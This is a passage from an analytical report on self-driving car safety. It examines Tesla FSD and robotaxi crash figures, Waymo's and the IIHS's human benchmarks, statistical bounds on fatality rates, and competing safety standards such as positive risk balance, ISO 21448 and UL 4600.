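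Motorhead (2026) argues in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* that Tesla's FSD has become more dangerous over the past year, because crashes with deployed airbags from January to September rose by 160% on motorways and 186% elsewhere compared with the previous year. But mileage grew about as fast. *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims* (Tesla North, 2025) reported 3.6 billion miles for the November 2025 edition, and the October 2026 figure is 163% higher. The periods do not match exactly, but these numbers show no clear change in airbag crashes per mile.

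Tesla's report has no separate figure for deaths. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, found four fatal crashes among the 236 driver-assistance crashes that Tesla reported to NHTSA for July 2026. Tesla's customers drove an average of about 790 million miles a month with FSD over the past year, so four fatal crashes in a month would be about one per 200 million miles, compared with a US average of about one per 100 million. But one month is too short for a reliable rate, and the crash count also includes Autopilot.

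### What would happen without the driver?

None of these figures shows how safely FSD would drive without a supervising driver. In its dossier, Tesla attributes the low collision rates partly to the driver's ability to take over, and the collision figures leave out the errors that drivers corrected.

The missing information could change the result substantially. If software errors caused every major collision, and drivers caught 70% of the errors that would otherwise have caused one, removing the drivers would raise the rate from one collision per 6 million miles to one per 1.8 million. If drivers caught 95%, the rate would rise to one per 300,000. The real increase would be smaller, because other road users cause some of the collisions.

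A perfect record may also be weak evidence of safety. Tesla's engineers drove 793,000 miles with FSD in Europe without a collision "due to FSD (Supervised) performance". Manually driven Teslas in North America average about 0.4 major collisions over that distance, so an ordinary driver would probably have had none either. The phrase "due to" also means that someone had to judge the cause of any collision before counting it.

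### Tesla's robotaxis, with and without monitors

Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with a safety monitor in each car, and began removing the monitors on 22 January 2026. By the end of September it had reported 43 robotaxi crashes to NHTSA, and Motorhead attributes 19 to cars with a monitor and 24 to cars without one. Two of the crashes in cars with a monitor involved injuries, as did at least one in cars without one. Across the 43 crashes, the median speed beforehand was 1 mph and the highest was 29 mph, according to UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months*.

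Critics calculated early on that the monitored cars crashed much more often than human drivers. In *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*, Jacobs counted nine crashes in roughly 500,000 miles, or one per 55,000. He compared this with one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles for human drivers, or one per 200,000 after an adjustment for unreported crashes. The cars' crash rate was thus nine times the human rate by the first benchmark, but less than four times by the second.

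Dagens' *Tesla robotaxis crashing far more often than human drivers* cites a later Electrek estimate of 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles, four times the rate of minor collisions in Tesla's own US average. The two rates count different things, because the 14 crashes include a collision between a bus and a stationary robotaxi and two in which a robotaxi reversed into a pole or tree, and many bumps of this kind would never enter the US average. Still, trained monitors were there to prevent crashes, so the record was hardly evidence that the cars were ready to drive without them.

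The driverless cars had about one reported crash per 80,000 miles, if Motorhead's estimate of nearly two million miles by the end of September is right. The software, routes and cities changed as well as the monitoring, so this rate does not show that removing the monitors made the cars safer.

Tesla compares injuries instead. TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* reports that by 18 October the driverless fleet had covered 3.1 million miles with no injuries and no deployed airbags, while Tesla estimates that human drivers would have had 9.1 injury crashes. However, The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* lists a robotaxi that hit a pothole at 29 mph in Dallas in September, after which a passenger claimed to have sought medical care, but it does not establish whether a monitor was on board. Motorhead also counts an injury crash among the driverless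 cars.

The choice of benchmark matters more than one such crash. The next table shows the probability that ordinary drivers would have had one injury crash or none over 3.1 million miles, assuming crashes happen independently. Driverless Future calculated the lowest benchmark from police-reported crashes across the United States in 2015.

| Human benchmark, injury crashes per million miles | Expected in 3.1 million miles | Chance of one or none |
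|---|---|---|
| 2.9 (implied by Tesla's estimate) | 9.1 | 0.1% |
| 1.98 (Waymo's benchmark for Phoenix) | 6.1 | 1.5% |
| 0.56 (US average in 2015) | 1.7 | 48% |

If Tesla's benchmark is fair, its cars have almost certainly driven more safely than people, even with one injury. Against the national average, the same record would be unremarkable. That average understates how often people crash on city streets, because it includes motorways and omits unreported crashes. But the robotaxis avoid motorways and mostly drive slowly, so they should be compared with people driving on the same streets at the same hours.

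Tesla's figure of zero also covers only part of its testing. AutoGuide notes that it excludes miles with safety monitors and Cybercabs that have a steering wheel and a test driver. Those test cars had four reported crashes in September, one at 53 mph and two with minor injuries. Tesla has kept the descriptions of the crashes confidential.

Some of the robotaxi crashes happened during the fallback. According to Motorhead, a remote operator was driving in five crashes, and in four of these the car had already stopped or could not continue by itself. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes one from July 2025, in which the monitor asked for help and the remote operator drove the car up a kerb and into a metal fence. Tesla listed its automated system as engaged in all five reports. A reader who relied on that entry would blame the software for the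 operator's driving and overlook the danger of the fallback.

### One fatal error in ten billion decisions

Some claims count decisions instead of miles. In *Humans are very reliable agents*, Alyssa Vance tried to show how far machine-learning models were from human reliability in 2022. She started from about one traffic death per 100 million miles in the United States and assumed that a driver makes 100 decisions per mile:

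100,000,000 miles × 100 decisions per mile = 10,000,000,000 decisions per death.

One fatal error in ten billion decisions is a reliability of 99.99999999% (Vance mistakenly wrote one more nine). She compared this with a text-generation system by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, that was about 99.997% reliable, failing about once in 33,000 times. On these figures, the system's failure rate was about 300,000 times people's rate of fatal errors. She described the numbers as rough estimates but was confident that people would be far more reliable on any reasonable estimate.

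The comparison is between fatal errors by people and errors of any kind by the model. As a commenter replied, drivers can correct most wrong decisions with another decision. If *p* is the chance of an error per decision and *q* is the chance that an error kills someone, Vance's figures give only the product, *pq* = 1 in 10 billion. A driver who makes an error every 100 miles, or once in 10,000 decisions, would match that figure if one error in a million were fatal. Even crashes are rarely fatal. Driverless Future's data imply about one fatal crash per 195 that police recorded.

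The number of decisions per mile is also arbitrary. Assuming ten per mile makes the human error rate one in a billion, and assuming 1,000 makes it one in 100 billion, although the number of deaths is the same.

The decisions are also not independent. Suppose software gets one check in 1,000 wrong. If the errors are independent, it will get five successive checks wrong once in 10¹⁵ attempts. If whatever causes the first error also causes errors at the other four checks, it will do so once in 1,000. Long runs of errors do happen. Uber's software in Tempe tracked a pedestrian for 4.4 seconds without identifying any danger. People make such runs of errors too, for instance when driving drunk or half asleep.

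A safe fallback changes the calculation further. Let *d* now be the share of errors that the car detects in time, *q*ₘ the chance that a missed error kills someone, and *q*ₓ the chance that a fallback does. To match one death per ten billion decisions, the car may err at a rate of

*p* = 10⁻¹⁰ / [(1 − *d*)*q*ₘ + *dq*ₓ].

The table uses invented values and ignores false alarms.

| Assumptions | Error rate that matches human drivers |
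|---|---|
| Every error kills someone | 1 in 10 billion |
| One error in 10,000 kills someone, and the car has no fallback | 1 in 1 million |
| The car also detects 90% of errors, and one fallback in a million kills someone | 1 in 109,000 |
| It detects 99% of errors, with the same fallback | 1 in 20,000 |
| It detects 99% of errors, but a fallback is as deadly as a missed error | 1 in 1 million |

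With the good detector and the safe fallback, the car could err 500,000 times as often as Vance's figure suggests. Even a system that failed as often as Redwood's would be reliable enough. The car would be less useful, though, because at one error in 20,000 decisions it would have to stop or hand over control about every 200 miles.

Vance is still right that a model's average test score is a poor guide to failures that happen once in millions of miles. The detector and the fallback would need testing at that scale too. Her figure for human drivers also reflects more than their skill. Another commenter gave part of the credit to the engineers who design roads and vehicles so that a driver's mistake does less harm.

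### Questions to ask about a reliability figure

- What counts as an event, and who decides in doubtful cases?
- Did the system request the takeover, or did the person notice the error first?
- How many errors did the person correct, and how many of them would have caused a crash?
- On which roads and in what conditions did the car drive, and who chose when to switch the system on?
- For how long after a handover does the company still attribute a crash to the system?
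- Does the human benchmark use the same definition of a crash, with similar cars, drivers and roads?
- How many events would an ordinary driver have had over the same distance?
- Do the figures include crashes that happened during or after a fallback?

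## What do the crash rates of driverless fleets show?

A robotaxi with nobody at the wheel has no driver to catch its errors before they become crashes. Its rate of injury crashes therefore measures fairly directly *R*, the risk per mile in the model of the safe-failure argument. The rate includes the injury crashes that follow from silent failures and most of those that follow from fallbacks, so estimating *R* doesn't require knowing how often the software overlooked something strange.

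Waymo is the only company that publishes enough mileage to calculate a crash rate well. By the end of June 2026, according to Waymo, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares their crashes with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from its published percentages and differences.

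| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

The 183 injury crashes amount to 0.67 per million miles, compared with a human benchmark of 3.77. Waymo counts crashes that other people caused and injuries to people outside its cars. Its cars had 93% fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian and 86% fewer that injured a cyclist.

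### How Waymo builds its human benchmark

Raw crash reports are no basis for a comparison, because robotaxi companies have had to report contacts that few drivers would mention to anyone. In 41% of the collisions that Waymo reported, leaving aside those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. Waymo therefore concentrates on injuries and airbags, and builds its benchmark in four steps:

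1. Its researchers take police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where its cars operate. They keep passenger vehicles on surface streets and leave out freeways.
2. They count the vehicles that crashed, not the crashes.
3. They divide the recorded rate of injury crashes by 0.68, which raises it by 47%, to allow for the 32% that police never hear about. They make no such correction for serious injuries or airbags.
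4. They divide the map into small areas and weight each area's human crash rate by the share of Waymo's miles driven there.

Waymo counts its crashes per mile that its own cars drive, so a human crash rate is comparable only if it counts each vehicle in a crash. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. A robotaxi that crashes once in 100 miles has the same crash rate as each of them, but it would look twice as dangerous compared with one crash per 200 miles.

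Weighting by area can change the result just as much. If a city's centre has six injury crashes per million miles, its outskirts have two, and people drive a quarter of their miles in the centre, the citywide average is three. For a robotaxi fleet that drives three quarters of its miles in the centre, the matching human benchmark is five. If the fleet has two injury crashes per million miles, its rate is 33% below the citywide average but 60% below the matching benchmark.

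The benchmark also changes when a fleet's routes change. For Phoenix, the June 2026 edition gives 1.95 injury crashes per million miles, compared with the 1.98 used in the earlier examples.

### The Insurance Institute's count

In *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) excluded robotaxi crashes that people would not have reported, rather than estimating the crashes that people fail to report.

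| What remained | Number |
|---|---|
| Records filed with NHTSA by all companies, July 2021 to December 2024 | 1,692 |
| Separate incidents, without duplicates and updates | 977 |
| Crashes on public roads with the automation driving and a usable description | 736 |
| Crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police | 159 |
| Those involving Waymo cars | 89 |
| Those involving Waymo cars without a human driver | 64 |

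The three researchers narrowed the 736 crashes to 159 by reading every description and asking whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no famous name. Two of the three had to agree, and they settled the remaining cases by discussion. They answered "yes" for 80 crashes and "maybe" for 79. They kept the "maybe" crashes in the count, which makes the robotaxis look worse.

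Waymo's 64 crashes over about 50 million miles amount to 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles on roads other than freeways, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval: 60 to 75%). Its rate of crashes known to have injured someone was 81% lower, based on 14 Waymo crashes. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, said that "on a limited scale, these driverless cars are safer than human drivers."

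The result depends on which crashes the researchers counted. They started with 372 crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars, or 7.4 per million miles, which is 83% more than the human rate of police-reported crashes. They then excluded 308 as too minor. Waymo's record would be as bad as the human one only if at least 139 of those exclusions were wrong.

Some of the records mention police involvement, which allows a partial check of the researchers' sorting. Across all companies, police involvement was mentioned for 68% of the crashes the researchers marked "yes" and 16% of those they dismissed. If 16% of Waymo's dismissed crashes belonged in the count, its rate would rise to about 2.3 per million and still be 44% below the human rate. Sorting errors can therefore change the size of Waymo's advantage, but only very poor sorting could account for all of it.

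### Why San Francisco looks so different

The overall reduction of 68% conceals a wide spread between cities.

| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |

Austin's 3% increase can be set aside, since one fewer crash would have made it a 48% reduction. Streetsblog USA's *report waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain San Francisco's result. Another difficulty, according to Teoh and colleagues, is that Waymo drove mostly in the city itself, while their human figures also cover Oakland and other surrounding areas, because official mileage data come in that form.

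The next table shows how much the benchmark matters by comparing Waymo's own latest injury-crash rates with both benchmarks. The institute's human rates have been divided by the same 0.68 to allow for unreported crashes. All rates are per million miles.

| City | Waymo's rate | Waymo's benchmark | Reduction | Institute's human rate, corrected | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% | 1.96 | 71% |
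| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% | 2.54 | 66% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% | 2.09 | 75% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% | 1.87 | 64% |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles the benchmarks agree almost exactly, although one research group works for Waymo and the other for an institute that insurers fund. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is more than three times as high as the institute's. Much of the gap presumably comes from the weighting, since Waymo drives in the dense parts of the city, where people crash more often. That is a good reason for a higher benchmark, but Waymo's most impressive city result then depends heavily on one adjustment.

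If the institute's corrected rates replaced Waymo's benchmark in all four cities, the overall reduction in injury crashes would be about two thirds, not 82%. This figure is rough because the periods differ and the police areas are broader than Waymo's, but the reduction is still large.

### Easier roads, better weather and newer cars

Neither benchmark exactly matches Waymo's driving conditions. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes in the institute's study happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. The researchers did not know how many miles either group drove at each limit, so the difference may reflect slower routes, which would mean milder injuries. But 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of the human drivers'.

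In the L.A. Times article *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes*, Matthew Raifman, who studies automated vehicles at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks they are "likely quite safer than human drivers for most driving conditions", but only in the places where they are allowed to operate today. Waymo acknowledges that its cities have little snow and that it cannot adjust for the time of day with its mileage sources.

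Waymo can also suspend its service in a flood or a power cut, while people keep driving and crashing. Suppose 5% of human miles fall in such conditions and are three times as dangerous as the rest. Those miles would raise the human benchmark by 10%, and excluding them would lower Waymo's advantage from 82% to about 80%. Suspensions could explain the whole gap only if most of the city's injury crashes happened during them. But they do remove some of the situations in which the safe-failure argument needs testing.

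The human benchmark includes old cars and drunk drivers. In a study that the insurer Swiss Re conducted with Waymo, covering about 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than the general population of drivers and 90% fewer than drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021, so the age of the cars explains little of the difference. Nobody has an equally good figure for sober, attentive drivers, because mileage records do not distinguish them from other drivers.

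Some robotaxis are empty when they crash, which can lower their injury rate without making their driving any safer. In the institute's study, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty, and 25 of those 31 crashes damaged only property, compared with 18 of the 33 with somebody on board. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with deployed airbags are down by 82%, the same as injury crashes, which answers most of the objection.

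Waymo's control of the mileage data is a more basic concern. Crash reports go to NHTSA, but no federal rule requires a company to disclose its miles, so the institute also had to use Waymo's numbers and its study does not check them independently. Waymo would have to overstate its mileage more than fivefold to show an 82% reduction if there were none, which seems very unlikely. A smaller exaggeration, or some unreported crashes, would be harder for outsiders to detect.

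The lack of a reporting rule matters more for the rest of the industry, because a company with a bad record has a strong incentive to keep its mileage private. Cruise had 41 driverless crashes in the institute's police-reportable group, but the researchers could not calculate its crash rate without knowing its mileage. William Riggs of the University of San Francisco told the L.A. Times that the best systems crash less often than people, but that nobody can yet say this of the industry as a whole.

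### Do the fallbacks show up as crashes?

Braking or stopping where other drivers do not expect it should make a car more likely to be hit from behind. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers, but were hit from behind only 40% less often. The 40% figure comes from 13 crashes, and its confidence interval just includes no difference. Waymo's larger data set has the same pattern, with 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections but only 48% fewer front-to-rear injury crashes.

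Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examines 78 driverless Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or deployed an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in half of those the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light. Unexpected stops may be part of the reason for the rear-end crashes, but a car can do little about a driver behind it who isn't looking. When Waymo's cars did make mistakes, they were nearly always too cautious.

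This gives the safe-failure argument limited support. If fallbacks caused many injuries on city streets, Waymo's cars would probably be hit from behind more often than other cars, and they are not. Fallbacks also can't cause more injury crashes than the cars have in total, which is 0.67 per million miles. If the cars fell back every 500 miles, as the imaginary car did, then *f*, the chance of an injury crash per fallback, would be at most about one in 3,000 for the crashes that Waymo counts, well below the break-even value of one in 1,440. But if they fell back only every 10,000 miles, *f* could be as high as one in 150. Waymo does not publish how often its cars fall back, so its crash rate limits the danger of fallbacks per mile but not the danger of each one.

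The count also has a gap in how it covers fallbacks. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not qualified for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right-hand lane, about 30 metres past the entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. Drivers went around it for more than two minutes before an SUV steering past it collided with a pickup truck. The pickup broke through a steel railing and fell more than 15 feet to the road below, and two of its passengers complained of back pain.

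Waymo's comparison leaves out crashes like this one, in which its car was not hit, because police records do not list a human-driven car that contributed to a crash without being hit. The same rule therefore applies to both sides, but it treats them equally only if people leave cars in dangerous places as often per mile as robotaxis do, and no source establishes that. Waymo is correct that its statistics include collisions with its stopped cars, but they omit crashes those cars contribute to without being hit.

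The count also omits delays caused by driverless cars. In *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion*, DeLatte (2026) reports that an empty Waymo blocked emergency crews after a fatal gas explosion in Dallas.

### How many miles would it take to learn about deaths?

Waymo does not publish a separate death rate because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant result. Instead, it counts fatal crashes among those with serious injury or worse. It also cites its own simulations of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. These simulations are useful, but because they recreate past crashes, they include only mistakes that people have already made.

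The number of miles needed on real roads follows from a short calculation. If fatal events happen independently at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance of seeing none in *n* miles is

*P*(0) = e^(−*rn*).

A high rate makes a clean record unlikely. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have a chance of only 5%:

e^(−*rn*) = 0.05, so *rn* = −ln 0.05 = 2.996, and *r* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a fleet drives 100 million miles without a death, we can be 95% confident that its death rate is below three per 100 million miles. The American average is about one, so the fleet could still be more dangerous than the average car.

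Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock turned the question round in *Driving to Safety* (2016) and asked how far a fleet must drive without a death to match human drivers. They took the American rate as 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which gives

*n* = 2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

If a fleet has deaths but is truly 20% safer than human drivers, researchers need about 43 deaths, or about five billion miles of driving, before the upper bound on its estimated death rate falls below the human rate. Kalra and Paddock warn in their abstract, which Schneier quotes in full in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, that some demonstrations of safety would take hundreds of billions of miles. They conclude that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety" before putting cars on sale.

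Waymo has now driven almost exactly the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but the rule for zero events no longer applies, because its cars have been involved in at least three fatal crashes:

- In January 2025, a collision in San Francisco involving at least five vehicles and an empty Waymo killed one person, according to L.A. Times.
- In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Arizona ran into the back of a Waymo and fell into the road, where another car hit him.
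- In August 2026, an SUV in Dallas struck a man on foot, who then fell into the opposite lane. Police say a Waymo hit him there. Waymo says that its car had slowed to about 5 mph and that he struck its left rear, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car*.

Waymo does not appear to have been at fault in any of these crashes. They still count, because the human statistics also include crashes in which the driver was blameless. A company that removed such crashes only from its own record would be comparing its at-fault crashes with all human crashes.

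The Dallas crash happened after June, in a city outside the five areas, which leaves two known fatal crashes in the 271.3 million miles. Later cases could add to the total. A woman was critically injured in Los Angeles in July when a car hit a pedestrian, swerved and struck a Waymo (ABC7 San Francisco, *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California*, 2026). A crash involving two Waymos in November left someone with life-threatening injuries (Wong, *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3*, 2026).

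The distance needed grows with each event. The calculation is the same, except that it now finds the rate at which so few events would have a 5% chance of occurring. The last column replaces the national death rate with a fairer comparison from the institute's data. On non-freeway roads in Waymo's cities, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles.

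| Fatal events | Upper bound on the expected number | Miles needed, at 1.09 per 100 million | Miles needed, at 2.2 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 275 million | 136 million |
| 1 | 4.7 | 435 million | 215 million |
| 2 | 6.3 | 578 million | 286 million |
| 3 | 7.8 | 711 million | 352 million |

By the fairer comparison, human drivers would have been involved in about six fatal crashes over the distance Waymo has driven, and they would have had two or fewer about 6% of the time. The data therefore suggest fewer deaths with Waymo but fall just short of settling the matter, and a single fatal crash missed by news reports would weaken that evidence considerably.

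The evidence on serious injuries is much stronger than the evidence on deaths, with three crashes where 58 were expected, and deaths would probably fall as well. But deaths happen disproportionately at high speed, and Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets.

### Old software and new cities

Waymo has changed its software many times, but all these calculations treat the 271 million miles as if one unchanged driver had driven them. More than 80% of the miles date from after the period that the institute studied. Waymo defends pooling the miles because smaller portions would give weaker statistics, and because recent miles make up most of the total anyway.

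This hides the effect of a single release. The software that drove past stopped school buses was in use for about 11 weeks, during which a fleet driving two million miles a week would cover 22 million miles. At Waymo's average rate, about 15 injury crashes would be expected over that distance. If a faulty release doubled that number to 30, analysts would probably notice. But only 0.24 crashes with serious injury or worse would be expected, and analysts would almost certainly not detect a doubling of that number before the next release.

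New cities also have too few serious crashes to judge safety by. Waymo's table shows a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes for Atlanta, but human drivers would be expected to have only about two such crashes over the same 8.6 million miles, and 15% of the time they would have none by chance. A city with snow would add conditions that are rare in the pooled data.

A crash rate can fall because reporting rules change, even if the software has not improved. The L.A. Times reports a drop from about 57 crashes per million miles in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026, but part of that drop comes from a June 2025 rule change, when NHTSA stopped requiring reports of many minor contacts.

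### What a good average can hide

Waymo argues that its cars now drive so many miles that they regularly meet challenging situations, and that their crash rate could not be so low if they handled many of these situations badly. This argument is convincing for situations like a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car, but less so for those that a fleet meets a few hundred times in its history.

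Suppose one kind of situation arises once every million miles, and the car handles it so badly that it injures someone one time in 20. Waymo's fleet would have met it about 271 times, with about 14 injury crashes. These would add 0.05 to a rate of 0.67 per million miles. Chance makes that rate uncertain by about 0.10 in either direction, so nobody could detect the problem from the average. If the situation then became ten times as common, because of a new city or a long season of roadworks, it would add 0.5 and nearly double the rate.

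The most dangerous failures may not have hurt anyone yet. SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* reports that a Waymo drove into a freeway construction zone on 5 November 2026, and that another tried to overtake highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic the next day. The article mentions no injuries. California's Department of Motor Vehicles nevertheless suspended the company's driverless freeway service as "an imminent hazard to public safety", citing repeated incursions since May. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Waymo then paused freeway rides nationwide. A crash rate from city streets offers almost no guidance on the risk the department was judging, which was what might happen the next time a car drove among road workers at freeway speed.

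## By what standard would such a car count as safe?

Two people can agree on every number in a car's safety record and still disagree about whether the car is safe, because they apply different standards. They might disagree, for example, about an imaginary fleet of driverless cars that drives 500 million miles in a year and injures 500 people, half as many as human drivers would have injured on the same roads. But as in Koopman's stop-sign example, the software occasionally mistakes a road worker's portable stop sign for a fixed one, so the car stops, sets off again and hits the worker. No attentive driver would do this. The software doesn't detect its mistake, so it doesn't trigger a fallback.

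| People injured in a year (invented numbers) | Human drivers | The fleet |
|---|---|---|
| People in vehicles | 800 | 380 |
| Pedestrians and cyclists | 196 | 110 |
| Road workers | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 |

The misread signs account for all ten injuries to road workers.

### Fewer injuries than human drivers

The most common standard is a positive risk balance, which means that automated cars cause less harm in total than human drivers would. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) traces the idea to a German government ethics commission, which in 2017 opposed licensing automated systems unless they were expected to bring "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". The imaginary fleet easily meets this standard if it is compared with all human drivers.

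Such a car may fail the standard if it is compared with better drivers or better cars. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020), for example, mentions the option of comparing automated cars with unimpaired drivers only. The next table, again with invented numbers, shows how the choice of comparison changes the result.

| Human drivers in the comparison | People they would injure | The fleet's injuries |
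|---|---|---|
| All drivers, in cars of average age | 1,000 | 50% fewer |
| Sober, attentive drivers, in cars of average age | 600 | 17% fewer |
| Sober, attentive drivers, in new cars with automatic emergency braking | 450 | 11% more |

The last row illustrates what Koopman and Widen call a risk subsidy. A company adds safety equipment that prevents many crashes, then adds automated driving that causes some, and the car still crashes less often than older cars. They cite an analysis by Goodall, which estimated that early users of one automation feature crashed 11% more often with it on than off, but still much less often than the average American vehicle.

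The right comparison depends on the decision. A city deciding whether to admit robotaxis should compare them with what they would replace, including old cars and drunk drivers. A sober owner of a new car deciding whether to let the software drive should look at the last row.

People may also want a large margin. Koopman and Widen cite 2018 research by Liu and colleagues, which found that people might tolerate a car four to five times as safe as a human driver, but that broad acceptance would require a hundredfold improvement. The fleet is only twice as safe. A poor comparison alone can create a twofold difference, because the death rate per mile in Pennsylvania differs by a factor of about five between the safest and most dangerous types of road.

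### As safe as a careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a standard higher than the average driver's. It requires the government to write safety principles that aim for safety "equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human drivers". The principles must also aim to make British roads safer than they would be without automated vehicles. The UK Department for Transport published a draft in *Automated Vehicles: Statement of Safety Principles Consultation* (June 2026).

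If the second row of the table describes careful and competent drivers, the fleet is safer overall than they are. But such a driver would have waited for the road worker, so the fleet is less safe in that situation. The Act's phrase "level of safety" could refer to either comparison.

The department prefers to examine how a car behaves, including whether it anticipates hazards and obeys temporary restrictions at roadworks. It considered but rejected a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. British trials will be too small to show statistically whether a car meets such a target, and collision figures arrive only after the government has authorised the car.

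A behavioural test avoids that delay but can easily miss a rare error. Suppose the software misreads a worker's sign once in 1,000 encounters. An examiner who staged 100 encounters would have less than a 10% chance of seeing the mistake, so the fleet could pass and then hit ten workers in its first year.

Participants in the department's workshops also found "careful and competent" somewhat ambiguous. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering a more concrete definition for automated lane keeping systems, namely a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. Even that driver sometimes makes mistakes, so requiring software to do at least as well in every situation compares it with a person who never does. That requirement could keep a car off the road for one strange error, no matter how many ordinary crashes it prevented.

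At a minimum, "every situation" should mean every situation in which the car will drive. Scientific American's *To Make Autonomous Vehicles Safe, We Have to Rethink "Autonomous" and "Safe"* (2018) argues against a single comprehensive driving test for this reason. A shuttle doesn't need to handle a snowy roundabout at dusk if it runs only in clear weather on wide, well-mapped streets.

### No unreasonable risk from a hazard

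Engineers usually work through hazards one at a time. ISO 26262, an international standard for faults in vehicle systems, defines safety as the "absence of unreasonable risk". Its companion, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the sensors are too limited or the engineers overlooked a requirement. It allows no unreasonable risk from hazards caused by "functional insufficiencies of the intended function or its implementation" (quoted in Koopman and Widen, 2024, *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*). A risk is unreasonable if it is unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts", so the definition leaves society to judge how much risk is acceptable.

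The fleet's trouble with portable signs is a functional insufficiency. Once the company knows about it, a good overall record is no longer enough to show that the car is safe, because the standard concerns the risk from this hazard. If a modest software change would remove that risk, the company could hardly call the risk reasonable.

The company might not have known about the problem before the first crash. Under ISO 21448, developers should search for unknown hazards until the remaining risk is reasonable, but Koopman and Widen doubt that they can always do this before deployment, given the heavy tail of rare hazards. The same car could therefore seem acceptable one day and unacceptable the next, only because somebody has discovered the problem.

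Judging hazards one at a time can also be too lenient. Suppose a company accepts any hazard that causes at most one injury crash per billion miles. If the car has 3,000 hazards that each reach this limit, together they cause three injury crashes per million miles, which is more than Waymo's human benchmark for Phoenix. ISO 26262 has no explicit requirement to add up the risks.

### A safety case

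UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles, strongly recommends adding up the risks. A vehicle is safe under the standard if it has an "acceptable post-mitigation risk at the item level as defined by the safety case". The "item" is the whole vehicle, and a safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment.

The developer writes the safety case and defines "safe" in it, so whether the fleet counts as safe depends on what the developer claimed. The record supports a claim that its cars would injure fewer people than human drivers, but the ten crashes refute any further claim that the cars would obey road workers as reliably as an attentive driver.

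UL 4600 also requires developers to monitor safety indicators after deployment and correct problems that emerge. A company that did this well might find the fault after the first misread sign, before anyone was injured. But a regulator or an independent reviewer would still have to judge whether the claims the company chose were demanding enough.

| Standard | Does the fleet pass? |
|---|---|
| Positive risk balance, compared with all drivers | Yes |
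| Positive risk balance, compared with sober, attentive drivers in new cars | No |
| Careful and competent driver, judged by total injuries | Yes |
| Careful and competent driver, judged in each situation | No |
| ISO 21448 | Not once the company knows of the hazard and could reasonably reduce it |
| UL 4600 | It depends on the claims in the safety case |

### Does a good average excuse a bad mistake?

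Philip Koopman accepts that automated cars should do no more harm in total than human drivers, but in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* he calls this "table stakes, not the final word". He and William Widen, a law professor, argue that a good average safety record does not excuse negligent driving or shifting risk onto other people.

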